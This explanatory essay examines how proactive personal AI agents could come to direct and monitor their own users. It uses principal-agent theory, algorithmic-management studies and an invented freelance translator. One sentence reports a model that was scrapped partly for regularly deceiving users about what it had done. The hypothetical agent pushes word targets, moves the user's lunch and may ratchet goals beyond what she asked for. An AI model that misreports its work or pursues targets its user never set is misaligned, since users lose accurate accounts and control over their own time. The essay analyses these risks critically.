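# When a personal AI agent manages its own user

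## Personal agents, principals and algorithmic management

A personal agent is AI software that acts for one user across that user's accounts. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can start tasks or send messages without waiting for a prompt. For example, it may go through the morning's email, find that a delivery clashes with a dentist's appointment, and propose a new time before the user notices the conflict. Meta and OpenAI both released such software to consumers in September 2026. They present it as help for the user, who names a goal and leaves the work to the agent.

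A personal agent is helpful because it knows what its user wants to achieve, can see her calendar and can message her at any hour. Those abilities are also most of what it needs to run her working day. Ride-hailing companies and warehouses have managed workers through software for more than a decade, a practice that researchers call algorithmic management. Research on this practice is the nearest thing to evidence on what happens when an agent starts to direct its own user. Its main limitation is that it concerns workers under a company's direction, whereas users of personal agents chose the software themselves.

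### What the products do

The main examples in December 2026 are OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse, and Instinct, from a startup of the same name. Muse is free for most uses. OpenAI at first offered Dots only with its more expensive plans, then extended them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide on 2 December, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Instinct, which people reach by text message or phone call, was still invitation-only in September, according to Product Hunt's *Instinct* listing.

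The ambition behind these products predates them. In 2025 the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, introduced Pulse, a feature that once a day turned a user's chats, feedback, email and calendar into a short set of updates. She complained that most agents still waited for instructions, and argued that the real advance would come from assistants that understood a user's goals and pursued them unasked. Her model was the human assistant. She wrote that wealthy people have always had one, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. Much of the case for personal agents is that they could save people this time.

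An agent of this kind needs a memory that outlasts the conversation. A dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user and then learns how the user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and will recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Users can tell Muse to forget things.

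A personal agent also needs access to the user's apps and data. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and has its own cloud computer and browser. Muse users grant access app by app, and can let the agent read their mail but not send any. Instinct has more access to the device, including the screen, audio and location as well as email, messaging and calendar, according to its Product Hunt listing. All three agents run on remote machines, so they keep working after the user puts the phone away. The software vendor Vellum describes Instinct as a single continuous conversation backed by a persistent computer, and says the agent will call or text the user unprompted.

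That last habit matters most here. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that since 28 October a dot has been able to text its user with updates that "may be relevant", a feature that began as a test for some American subscribers. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of agents and had rarely found a good use for one, describes setting up a dot on her phone more or less by accident. She gave it no further information, yet began to receive notifications about things it had spotted, which she found amazing. Keverenge describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices.

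The dot in that demonstration then waits for approval before placing the order. Approval requests are the companies' main answer to fears about software with access to a user's money and correspondence. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel must clear anything it sends to the internet. Dots come with Custom Rules, which let users require approval for certain actions or block them. Keverenge notes that when a dot starts background research by itself, it uses read-only tools. Users can watch, redirect or stop a dot's work in progress, and can pause the dot altogether.

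The marketing goes further than this description of a good assistant. According to Meta promotional material quoted by The National (2026), Muse draws up a plan for a goal the user has named and "tracks your progress". Meta says Muse will also help users coordinate their time and will adjust a training plan as the rest of their lives changes. OpenAI offers to help build a website for a user's side business and then to "keep looking for leads" as the business grows. An agent that books a flight saves the user work, but one that draws up a training plan gives her work to do and records whether she does it.

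### Principal and agent

Economists have a vocabulary for people who act on behalf of others. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service, and hands over some authority to decide. Shareholders and a chief executive stand in this relation, as do a house owner and an estate agent. The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent acts and whose goals the agent is supposed to serve. With a personal agent, the principal is the user. (Computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, for any software that acts with some independence. Dots and Muse are agents in both senses.)

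Economists worry about disloyalty in this arrangement. The agent has interests of its own and usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing. In the simplest textbook model, the agent chooses a level of effort *e*, and the principal sees only the output, *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck. The principal therefore cannot tell whether a bad result came from low effort or bad luck, and a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to try. The principal can instead tie pay to output, say *w* = *a* + *bx*. If effort costs the agent *ce*²/2, the agent does best by choosing *e* = *b*/*c*, so a larger share *b* increases effort but also makes the agent's pay depend more on luck. Other remedies include closer monitoring and guarantees of good conduct. Jensen and Meckling counted the costs of both, plus what the principal still loses when the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve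 the principal best.

The fear has carried over to AI agents, and it has some basis. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The provider may also have interests of its own, since Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. And an agent's mistakes can bind its principal. The compliance firm Captain Compliance quotes terms of service that allow Instinct to enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" in the user's name.

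Approval requests, activity logs and a second program that checks the agent are sensible defences against an agent that cheats or makes mistakes. But they mostly govern what the agent does to the outside world, such as the emails it sends and the money it spends, rather than what it asks of its own user. If the agent suggests that she start work an hour earlier, such an approval rule doesn't apply, because the suggestion spends no money and sends nothing to a third party.

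Loyalty does not settle that matter either. In the economists' model, the principal sets the target, measures the output and attaches consequences to the result, because the principal needs to secure the agent's effort. A personal agent that plans its user's week and tracks her progress has taken over the first two of those tasks and is measuring her effort, even if it is completely devoted to her goals.

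### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, measuring performance, and rewarding or penalising workers. The term comes from Lee, Kusbit, Metsky and colleagues (2015). *Working with Machines* is their study of ride-hailing drivers for Uber and Lyft, for which they interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and read drivers' posts in online forums. The drivers had little contact with human managers. An algorithm matched them with passengers and gave them seconds to accept. A map showed where high demand had raised fares, to draw drivers there. Passengers' star ratings fed into a score, and drivers with low scores could lose access to the app.

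Some drivers switched the app off to avoid areas or passengers they did not want, and some ignored the fare map because the high prices could disappear before they arrived. Many resented getting low ratings for things outside their control. Even so, the software influenced where and when they worked. It could do this without giving orders because refusals and low ratings had consequences.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research that followed and sorts employers' methods into six mechanisms. It builds on the economist Richard Edwards's older account of workplace control, in which managers direct work, evaluate it and discipline workers. The six mechanisms are two algorithmic forms of each function.

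| Function | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | A ride-hailing app hides the destination until the driver has accepted the trip. |
| Directing | Recommending | A map of high fares suggests where drivers should go next. |
| Evaluating | Recording | A freelance platform takes regular screenshots during the hours a worker bills. |
| Evaluating | Rating | An app averages passengers' stars into a score for each driver. |
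| Disciplining | Replacing | A platform shuts a low-scoring driver's account and sends the trips to others. |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | A driver who completes a set number of trips in a week earns a bonus. |

Personal agents already do some of this. Dots and Muse are designed to recommend, and an agent that tracks progress is recording. An agent that sorts its user's inbox restricts indirectly, because it decides which messages she sees first and perhaps which she never sees. Rating would be easy to add, since a weekly summary of targets met is already close to a score.

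The disciplinary pair fits much less well. An agent cannot dismiss its own user and give her job to somebody else, and it has no wages to withhold. Uber's software could cut off a driver's income, whereas somebody who is tired of her dot can pause it. This is the main reason for caution in applying findings about drivers to people who chose their own software, especially findings that depend on the fear of losing work. Findings about constant measurement, or about receiving the day's work piece by piece on a screen, may apply better. Direct evidence will take time, because nobody outside the companies has yet had Muse or Dots for more than a few months.

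### The translator

An invented example shows how the two relations can overlap. A freelance translator who earns about 3,000 euros a month connects a personal agent to her email, calendar and invoicing software and gives it one instruction: "Get my income to 4,000 euros a month."

The first fortnight is a relief. The agent chases two unpaid invoices, finds a publisher that needs someone with her languages, and drafts a letter, which she approves. It then proposes that she raise her rate and drafts messages telling her regular clients. She says no because she is afraid of losing them.

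The remaining option is to translate more. At ten cents a word, earning 4,000 euros a month takes 40,000 words, or 2,000 on each of twenty working days. She has been averaging 1,500. The agent blocks out her mornings for translation and moves her calls to the afternoon, which she finds she likes. It starts messaging her at half past eight with the day's text attached. In the fifth week it messages her at eleven to say that she is 300 words behind and could still finish on time if she moved lunch with a friend to Thursday. She moves the lunch. When a literary magazine offers her a short story at half her usual rate, the agent recommends that she decline and drafts a polite refusal for her to approve. She would have enjoyed the story, but she approves the refusal because the arithmetic is correct.

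This agent has done nothing wrong by the economists' standard, because it hid nothing from her and every step served the goal she had set. Nobody forced her either, since she approved each letter and could have paused the agent on any morning. Yet she now starts work when the agent tells her to, and it counts her words, although she hired it to serve her. Taken far enough, this becomes role reversal, where the agent directs and monitors the user's labour and the user cannot easily refuse or change the terms. She may not have reached that point, but she gave one instruction, in the first week, and has mostly been following instructions since. This leaves open at what point she stops being the one in charge.

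## When help becomes management

People in ordinary jobs have already met software that falls somewhere between a helper and a boss. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they dealt with in their daily work. Six were doctors and five worked in banks. The other five had jobs in which software allocated work or recommended decisions, and included two crew members at chain businesses, a supply chain analyst and a recruiting director. (Min Kyung Lee, one of the authors, also led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers.)

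Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at the person's workplace. The workers described their day, then showed the interviewer what they entered into the system, what came back and what they did next. The researchers coded the transcripts using 102 labels for recurring themes, such as a worker's inability to correct an output. They then compared the systems by asking who made the key decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

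In this comparison, AI played three roles. For the doctors, it was an assistant that flagged an anomaly on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor decided. In the banks, it was an arbiter that approved or refused a loan, and the banker only told the customer the result. In the remaining five jobs, it was a manager, meaning that people organised their work around its output, which they treated as the default.

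### How a recommendation becomes an order

The manager systems needed no special technical power. The recruiting director's software only made recommendations, just as a radiologist's does. Lee and colleagues classed it as a manager because his team usually followed the recommendation and, he said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." A radiologist who overrules the software doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone, because checking its suggestions is part of the job.

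Enforcement was more open for the two crew members, whose shifts and stations came from a scheduling system. Both described somebody coming in to check that staff were following it, once a week in one case. One said that staff complied for a while after the nagging and then went back to doing what they wanted. The supply chain analyst described how much it annoyed managers when one person deviated, because that upset the plan for everybody else. The penalties in these accounts are small, mostly a reprimand or an awkward explanation, but following the software avoided them, and that was enough to make it the normal thing to do.

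The workers also had trouble finding out what rules they were following. One crew member noticed that the same colleague was always assigned to the bar and suspected that the system was rewarding speed, but he had no way to check. He could have accepted any single assignment, but he wanted to know the rule behind them, because without knowing it he could hardly argue for a different rule.

The bankers also complained that they still had to answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide them had moved to the AI. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry. One banker said of customers whose loans the system had refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." When two friends applied in very similar circumstances, the system approved one and refused the other, and a loan officer could only tell them that he didn't know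 why. Two branch managers thought the system's decisions didn't account for whether a bankruptcy had followed a medical crisis or a natural disaster, and they had few ways to add that context.

A personal agent can put its user in a similar position. Instinct's terms already allow it to make commitments in a user's name. If the translator's agent promises a publisher a manuscript by the first of March and she can't meet that date, the publisher will complain to her. She is better off than the loan officer as long as she reads what she approves, because she can remove the date before the letter is sent.

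The study is small, and each role coincided with one line of work, so it cannot show whether the crew members' complaints came from the AI's role or from the kind of job they had. A bigger limitation here is that employers had adopted all five of the manager systems. The pressure to comply came from other people, such as the visitor with the checklist or the colleagues who expected an explanation. The user of a personal agent has no such people unless she invites them. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how often consumers will end up taking orders from their own software, but they do show how software that only recommends can come to direct people.

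### Four conditions

The test below is a synthesis, and no study has validated it. It joins this account of the manager role to the six mechanisms of algorithmic management, which come down to directing, evaluating and disciplining. Role reversal has taken place when all four of these things are true of an agent and its own principal:

1. The agent sets her tasks, her targets or her pace.
2. The agent monitors her performance.
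3. Deviating costs her something.
4. She cannot cheaply change the terms or stop.

Without the first condition, any strict record-keeper would count as a boss, even a time-tracking program that she cannot switch off but that never tells her what to do. Monitoring matters because an agent that never checks what she does is only an adviser. If she ignores its recommendation to write 2,000 words a day, nothing happens, because it has no basis for rewarding or penalising her.

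A consequence of deviating should count only if the arrangement with the agent adds it. If the translator takes a morning off she earns less, but that was true before she had an agent. Overlord, which its founders present as "an AI agent to replace self-control", can add several consequences. It can follow a user's location, computer activity and spending, and if he strays from his own rules it can block his apps, charge him money or text his friends. The recruiting director's case suggests that having to explain oneself also counts.

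The fourth condition is separate from the third because a user can escape a rule either by breaking it or by changing it. Let *p* be how much she loses by breaking a rule while it stands, and *q* how much she loses by changing the rule or quitting altogether. She can choose whichever loss is smaller, so the agent's hold on her is only as strong as min(*p*, *q*). Suppose the agent charges her $20 for a missed workout. If she can delete the rule for free a minute beforehand, the fine has no force. If deleting it costs $50, she will either exercise or pay the $20. Conversely, daily reminders that she can never turn off but can freely ignore are a nuisance but give her no reason to obey.

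The same reasoning applies to the crew members. They had no say over the scheduling system, so *q* was high, but ignoring it led only to some nagging, so *p* was low. The system should therefore have had a weak hold on them, and they should have drifted a good deal, as one of them described.

Since both costs can take any value, reversal comes in degrees, and products already on sale differ in how hard they make it. In *Held*, Bulajić describes an AI companion that locks the user's phone during hours she has asked it to protect. To unlock it, she types "I am breaking my commitment", and a partner she has named is notified. The typing is trivial, so the cost depends on how much she minds the partner knowing. Forfeit, an app for "habit contracts" from Overlord's makers, has lenient, normal and hard modes, and the hard mode allows no appeals. Beeminder's *How do I change my goal?* explains that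 a user of the goal-tracking service can make a goal harder at once, but an easier version takes effect only after seven days. Beeminder calls this delay the akrasia horizon, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement.

The other conditions vary too. An agent may direct one hour of the day or all of it, and may check a weekly total or every keystroke. A $5 fine is trivial for one user and the price of a meal for another. These scales have no natural point where help turns into management, so the test is more useful for showing which part of an arrangement has changed, and in which direction.

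The translator's agent sets her daily target and counts her words, so it meets the first two conditions. If she falls short, she gets a message at eleven o'clock and feels some discomfort, but she can lower the target in one sentence or pause the agent. By this test the agent is still a helper, though a pushy one. It could become a manager without imposing any fines or locks. If it accepts work on the assumption that she will translate 2,000 words every day, she can't lower the target without letting down clients who are counting on the delivery dates. The agent will have made the terms harder to change by being good at finding her work.

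### Six cases

The test should agree with common sense about familiar objects before anyone relies on it for new ones.

| Case | Sets tasks, targets or pace | Monitors performance | Deviation costs something | Hard to change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | No | No | No | No |
| Satellite navigation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human trainer | Yes | Yes | A little | A little |
| Calendar that fills free hours | Partly | Barely | No | No |
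| Agent that locks the phone until the user has written 2,000 words | If the agent chose the number | Yes | Yes | Until she finishes |
| Assistant supplied by an employer | Often | Often | Often | Yes |

An alarm clock rings at the hour its owner chose, cannot detect whether she got up, and stops when she presses a button. A much stricter tool for the same purpose is easy to build. One of Overlord's sample instructions has the agent telephone the user at seven and block his apps. He must then send a photograph of his fridge at 7:05, a video of himself brushing his teeth by 7:10, a photograph of a coffee by 7:20 and a photograph taken outdoors by 7:30, when the phone unlocks. If he misses a step, the agent calls him, and it charges him a dollar unless he tells it he is taking action. The agent monitors him closely and penalises him, but he wrote the timetable himself.

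Satellite navigation gives more instructions than almost any human boss, specifying every turn and tracking the driver's position to within a few metres. Yet hardly anybody feels managed by it, because a driver who ignores an instruction gets a new route and no reproach. A courier using the same software would feel managed if the firm logged each departure from the route and asked for an explanation. So neither the number of instructions nor the precision of the tracking is enough to turn help into management.

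A personal trainer comes closer to managing her client. She decides on the exercises, counts the repetitions and is visibly disappointed when he gives up early, and he may have to pay for a session he skips. People seek this out. GoalsWon sells a remote version in which a human coach reviews the client's progress at the end of each day, though the client sets the daily goals. Direction, monitoring and mild penalties can all be part of good help. The client stays in charge because he can say his knee hurts and get a different exercise, or finish the month and not come back. A trainer's authority also ends with the session, whereas a personal agent is there all day.

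Motion, a scheduling product, is a real example of the calendar that fills free hours. The user enters tasks with durations, deadlines and priorities, and Motion puts them in open slots on her calendar. When a meeting overruns or something urgent comes in, it rearranges the rest, so some tasks may move several times. The user chooses the tasks, but the software sets when she does them and by default fills her empty hours with work.

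She can easily get the hour back, however. Events from her connected calendars always override Motion's blocks, so if she enters lunch with a friend, the work moves. She can also pin a task to a time by hand. If the work does not fit into the available time, the software flags this and prompts her to adjust the plan, without penalising her. The translator's agent was less innocent when it proposed moving her lunch to make room for 300 words, because it put the target ahead of her time with her friend.

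The agent that locks a phone until its user has written 2,000 words resembles Cold Turkey's program Writer, which locks a computer. The user enters a number of words or minutes, and the program blocks everything else until she reaches it. "Once you click start, you can't go back," the company warns. When she reaches the goal, according to Cold Turkey's *Features* page, she can save and quit, or put off the decision for ten minutes. Writer gives her practically no way out before then, but she picked the number that morning, knowing what the day looked like, and tomorrow she can pick a smaller one or not open the program.

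If a personal agent picks the number, the arrangement meets all four conditions. If the translator's agent controlled her phone and a migraine stopped her at 1,700 words, she would be locked out because of a number she never chose, and the agent would set another in the morning. The parts of such a product exist separately. Meta says Muse will turn a goal into a plan and track the user's progress, while Overlord enforces rules that the user has written. A company that combined them would have an agent that both writes and enforces the rules. Overlord says it is for people who already ask friends to hold their Screen Time passcodes, and many of them would probably want the combined product.

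An assistant supplied by an employer may meet every condition even though no reversal has taken place. For example, a company might give its staff an assistant that sorts their mail, proposes each day's tasks and reports progress to their supervisor. Employees cannot change its settings and can only get rid of it by changing jobs. But if the company is the principal, the assistant is doing what its principal wants, and the employee has another boss. One of the crew members Lee and colleagues interviewed made the same comparison: "It's like a new manager."

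The case is harder when the employee also treats the assistant as her own. She has connected her private calendar and told it that she wants to be home by six. It now serves both her and her supervisor, and how it acts when the supervisor wants a report finished and she wants to leave shows whose interests it puts first. If it uses what she told it in confidence to rearrange her evening around the report, it seems fair to call that a reversal.

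### Agents that hire strangers

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for things that software cannot do, such as checking that a shop exists at a given address. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. A developer connects an agent to the platform, and the agent searches people's profiles by location and hourly rate. The agent then messages someone directly or posts a "bounty", a task with instructions and a price. The worker does the job and uploads proof, usually a photograph with a time or place attached. The platform holds the money in the meantime and, according to heise online's *Rent a human*, releases it only once the agent is satisfied.

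The agent sets the task, inspects the result and controls the pay. Workers can decline any job and lose little by stopping, which weakens the comparison with a boss. The main difference from role reversal, however, is that the agent works for someone other than the worker. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up to see the site from a worker's side, the agent usually acts for a company or a developer. The person who photographs the shop is a stranger it has hired. However strict it is with her, it still serves its principal, much as Uber's software serves Uber when it directs a driver.

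The commentary borrows a principle from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, that an arrangement should be judged by who actually has control rather than by what is on paper. It cites the UK Supreme Court's 2021 decision that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. The principle also suits personal agents. Their terms and settings pages will normally describe the user as the person in charge, but that description is weak evidence of who has control if she must wait a week or pay a $50 fine to change a setting.

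RentAHuman's publicity figures also need some care, because they count people who have signed up, not work done. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February and found 303, when the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Requesters had marked 37 of the listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any of the places on offer, so some may have been closed without anyone getting the job. The home page was advertising 12,049 bounties at the time, which matched the total number of places for workers across the 303 listings. A single listing may ask for hundreds of people to follow the same social media account.

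A snapshot of public listings can miss finished jobs that the site no longer displays. A co-founder told Becher in March that people had completed about 5,500 jobs, which is still less than one for every hundred of the 590,000 people then registered. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. In early December RentAHuman's home page advertised over 787,000 profiles but gave no total for completed jobs.

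AI may not even do most of the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 204 of the 303 listings to the ordinary website, where people post by hand, and the other 99 to the channels meant for software. The division is rough, because a person can use a software channel and a bot can operate a website. But a Wired reporter whose experience Becher recounts got a similar impression. The reporter cut his rate to $5 an hour, heard almost nothing, and found that human founders were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents to promote their own start-ups.

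The need behind the site is still real, because no agent can collect a parcel or water a plant. A personal agent can avoid paying someone to do these errands by asking its own user instead. The user won't be paid, and nobody will count the errand as a completed task.

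## Quotas and throughput metrics

The translator's agent gave her a target of 2,000 words a day because her clients pay by the word and software can count words. A throughput metric measures how much somebody completes per unit of time. It becomes a quota when missing a required amount has a consequence. So far, the only consequence for her is a message at eleven o'clock. She also checks terminology, rereads drafts and answers clients' questions, but the agent doesn't count any of that work.

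### What the count leaves out

The standard account of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In most earlier economic models, the worker had a single task, so a stronger reward could only produce more of it. In their model, the worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover.

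The argument starts with a worker who divides her effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and who finds both equally tiring. She does not mind working up to a point, so for a fixed wage she will do a reasonable day's work and divide it as her employer asks. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, she moves all her effort to it, because an hour on the other task is just as tiring and earns nothing extra. The employer cannot reward what he cannot measure, so he can protect the unmeasured task only by cutting the bonus on the measured one.

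Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero when the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, so she does best to pay him a fixed amount.

Many workers would do some of the unmeasured task anyway, because they care about it. For them the result is less extreme. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly, the best bonus is

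*b* = *v*₁ − *s* × *v*₂

where *v*₁ is the value of a little more of the measured task, *v*₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one, and *s* is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit added to the measured one. When the tasks compete for the same hours, *s* is positive and the bonus should be smaller than *v*₁. If doing one task makes the other easier, *s* is negative and a larger bonus is justified.

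The translator's tasks compete for her time. Suppose she works eight hours a day, spending *t*₁ hours on translating, which the agent counts, and *t*₂ hours on checking and client contact, which it does not. The day is worth 60√*t*₁ + 60√*t*₂ euros to her, including the future business that good work brings in. Because of the square roots, each further hour on a task adds less than the one before.

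| Hours translating | Hours checking and client contact | Counted value (€) | Uncounted value (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| 5 | 3 | 134 | 104 | 238 |
| 6 | 2 | 147 | 85 | 232 |
| 7 | 1 | 159 | 60 | 219 |

When she moves from an even split to seven hours of translating, the value the agent counts rises by almost a third, but the total value falls by 9%. Most of that loss comes at the end. The first hour she moves costs her about two euros and the third about thirteen, so a light emphasis on the count does little harm. The loss may also not appear for months, until a client who found mistakes doesn't come back. An agent that notices only the fall in income might then recommend translating more words.

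An agent can push the translator this way without praising or scolding her. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can strengthen the incentive for a task by rewarding it or by removing whatever competes with it. Her agent did the latter when it moved her lunch to Thursday.

This model may not apply to her, for two reasons. First, she is both the employer and the worker. In the model, the best bonus is zero when both want the same thing, because the worker will choose the right split without one. A target can therefore help her only if she would otherwise fail to do what she thinks best, which is covered in the later discussion of targets as self-restraint. Second, her agent pays no bonus, so it isn't obvious that a count alone would change her behaviour.

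*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that it would. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel and a more expensive one with better ratings. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Of those who saw numerical ratings, 51.6% chose the more expensive hotel, compared with only 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices.

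Chang and colleagues found the same shift towards whatever had a number in 20 of their 21 experiments, which involved over 23,000 people in all. The remaining experiment tested whether people treated a number as a hint that something was important, and found no sign that they did. Their main explanation is that numbers are easier to compare.

Because nobody paid or punished the hotel customers for favouring the number, the finding is more relevant to a personal agent than most workplace research is, although a single choice on a screen is very different from months of work in one's own trade. At five in the afternoon, the translator may have to choose between translating the last 300 words and rereading a contract, when only the words are counted.

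### Work games

People who work to a count also learn to meet it with little effort. Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* how workers do this in Amazon's American warehouses. Over two years, Cheon followed three worker-run online communities, at first for a few hours a week and later for at least twenty. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for an average of 81 minutes each. None of them was a manager, and she had no direct access to the warehouses.

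Each worker has a "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour. According to the forums, a newly hired picker, who fetches items from the shelves, must pick over 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. Workers who fall short risk discipline or dismissal. Software calculates the rate from barcode scans, and it also records gaps between scans as "time off task", which workers may have to explain to a manager.

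The scans cover receiving, stowing, picking and packing, but not what workers call indirect labour, such as restocking stations, clearing empty containers and training new staff. One worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand, or the system would have recorded idle time. But Amazon gives much of this work to separate people. That matches another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusions, that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong incentive for the first doesn't draw effort away from the second. A freelancer has nobody else to give the second job to, so the closest she can come to this separation is to reserve some hours for checking and forbid the agent to fill them.

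The workers had many tricks to keep their rates up. One picker printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them all without walking to each shelf. A worker with ten copies of the same book to put away scanned one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelved them all at once. Pickers who got a route with widely scattered items logged out for five minutes so that the system would assign it to somebody else. Friends at neighbouring stations stowed an item for each other during breaks so that the breaks would not show up.

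These workers met the metric, but a scan is also supposed to record that a particular item went to a particular place. With the ten books, that record is right only if the worker counted correctly. The same worker named mismatches between the internal inventory and the online store as Amazon's "biggest issue", although the study does not show that tricks caused them. When a picker gets rid of a bad route, a colleague has to walk it.

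Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied factory workers while doing the job himself. He and his workmates became absorbed in beating the quota for their machines, and he thought neither coercion nor the bonus fully explained how hard they worked at it. Winning made dull work bearable, but anyone trying to win had stopped questioning the rules, and the factory got more output. Most of the warehouse tricks likewise serve both workers and management, because workers who fool the scanner also deliver the high rates that management wants.

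This part of the study may apply to personal agents better than the rest, because people can treat scored work as a game even when no employer can dismiss them. The translator could raise her word count by taking on user manuals full of repeated sentences, or by accepting a machine's draft after barely glancing at it. She would mainly be cheating herself and her clients, but she might not see it that way when the workday is almost over and she is 200 words short.

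Human managers changed the recorded rates too. When a conveyor broke down and a worker's scans stopped, a manager could accept the worker's explanation and clear the record, or reject it and issue a warning. Some workers said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. One said that managers also hid hours in the system to protect their own figures, which are calculated as total volume divided by total hours and so rise when hours are removed. The study does not show managers changing the required rates.

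The accounts come only from workers active in forums where people swap tricks, so they cannot show how common any of this is. They do show how much a crude metric depends on somebody who can make exceptions. A personal agent has no floor manager, so the user has to make her own exceptions. Unlike a picker using a scanner, she can tell the agent that the morning's contract was unusually difficult, but this helps her only if the agent then lowers the day's target.

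### Targets that rise

Suppose the translator reaches 2,500 words a day, and the agent raises her target from there by 5% after every week in which she meets it. The target is 2,625 words after one such week, a rise she may hardly notice, but 3,191 after five and 4,072 after ten. She had asked for 4,000 euros a month, which 2,000 words a day already earns, so by then the agent is pursuing a goal she never gave it. It might do this simply because its designers took meeting a target as a sign that the target was too low.

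Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for cases where good performance now makes the same reward harder to earn later. Workers who expect this have a reason to hold back. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) studied a warehouse firm that paid bonuses based on a worker's speed divided by a target speed. Under the rule tested, the next target was the average of the worker's current speed and the speed of experienced colleagues. A worker who starts at the target and speeds up by 10% therefore raises her next target by 5%, and will then have to work 5% faster for the same bonus.

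The firm randomly assigned 1,294 new workers either to this ratchet rule or to fixed targets over the same weeks. Abeler and colleagues calculated that fully rational workers under the ratchet would slow down by at least 5.5%. The actual workers slowed down by 0.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, they slowed down by 1.0%. Workers at this warehouse did care about money, since their output had risen by about 12.5% when the firm first introduced bonuses.

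Most of the workers had not noticed that their output affected their later targets. When workers from the same warehouse did an online task under a similar rule, only 19% mentioned this effect when describing the best strategy. With a simpler version of the rule, 44% mentioned it, and workers held back about as much as the theory predicted.

The translator's ratchet is much easier to notice than the warehouse's. If the agent writes on Monday, "You managed 2,500 last week, so let's try 2,625," the translator can see exactly how much her good week raised her target. This evidence suggests that people are more likely to hold back when the ratchet is simple.

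It is less clear that she would go as far as hiding work from her own agent. The theory assumes a conflict of interest, in which the firm uses what it learns about a worker against her. Her agent gains nothing from her extra words, and she can tell it not to change the target. Hiding work would also hurt her, because if the agent treats 2,500 words as her limit, it will turn down jobs she could have done.

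She might still hide some of her output from the agent, as a worker might from a boss. People lie to their dentists about flossing, even though the dentist is on their side and they are paying for the advice. On a day when she translates 2,900 words, she may find it easier to keep 400 of them in a separate file for Friday than to argue about Monday's target. She is more likely to do this if the agent is hard to replace. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, reports an experiment in which workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all once it was introduced. By analogy, a user who can easily switch to another agent has less to fear from an honest count than one whose agent holds two years of her preferences and correspondence.

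### The case for targets

Targets can work. Goal-setting theory, developed by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, holds that specific, demanding goals improve performance more than a general resolution to do one's best. *My Goal Is to Lose 2.923 kg!*, a study of weight-loss goals, explains that a specific goal gives people a definite end point and lets them measure how far away it is. It cites earlier research in which people who set themselves a daily calorie figure lost more weight than people with vaguer intentions.

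The theory applies only if people accept the goal and are committed to it, get feedback on their progress, and have the ability and resources to reach it. A personal agent is well placed to give feedback, but it may not be able to judge what is within its user's ability, especially if it has only a few weeks of word counts.

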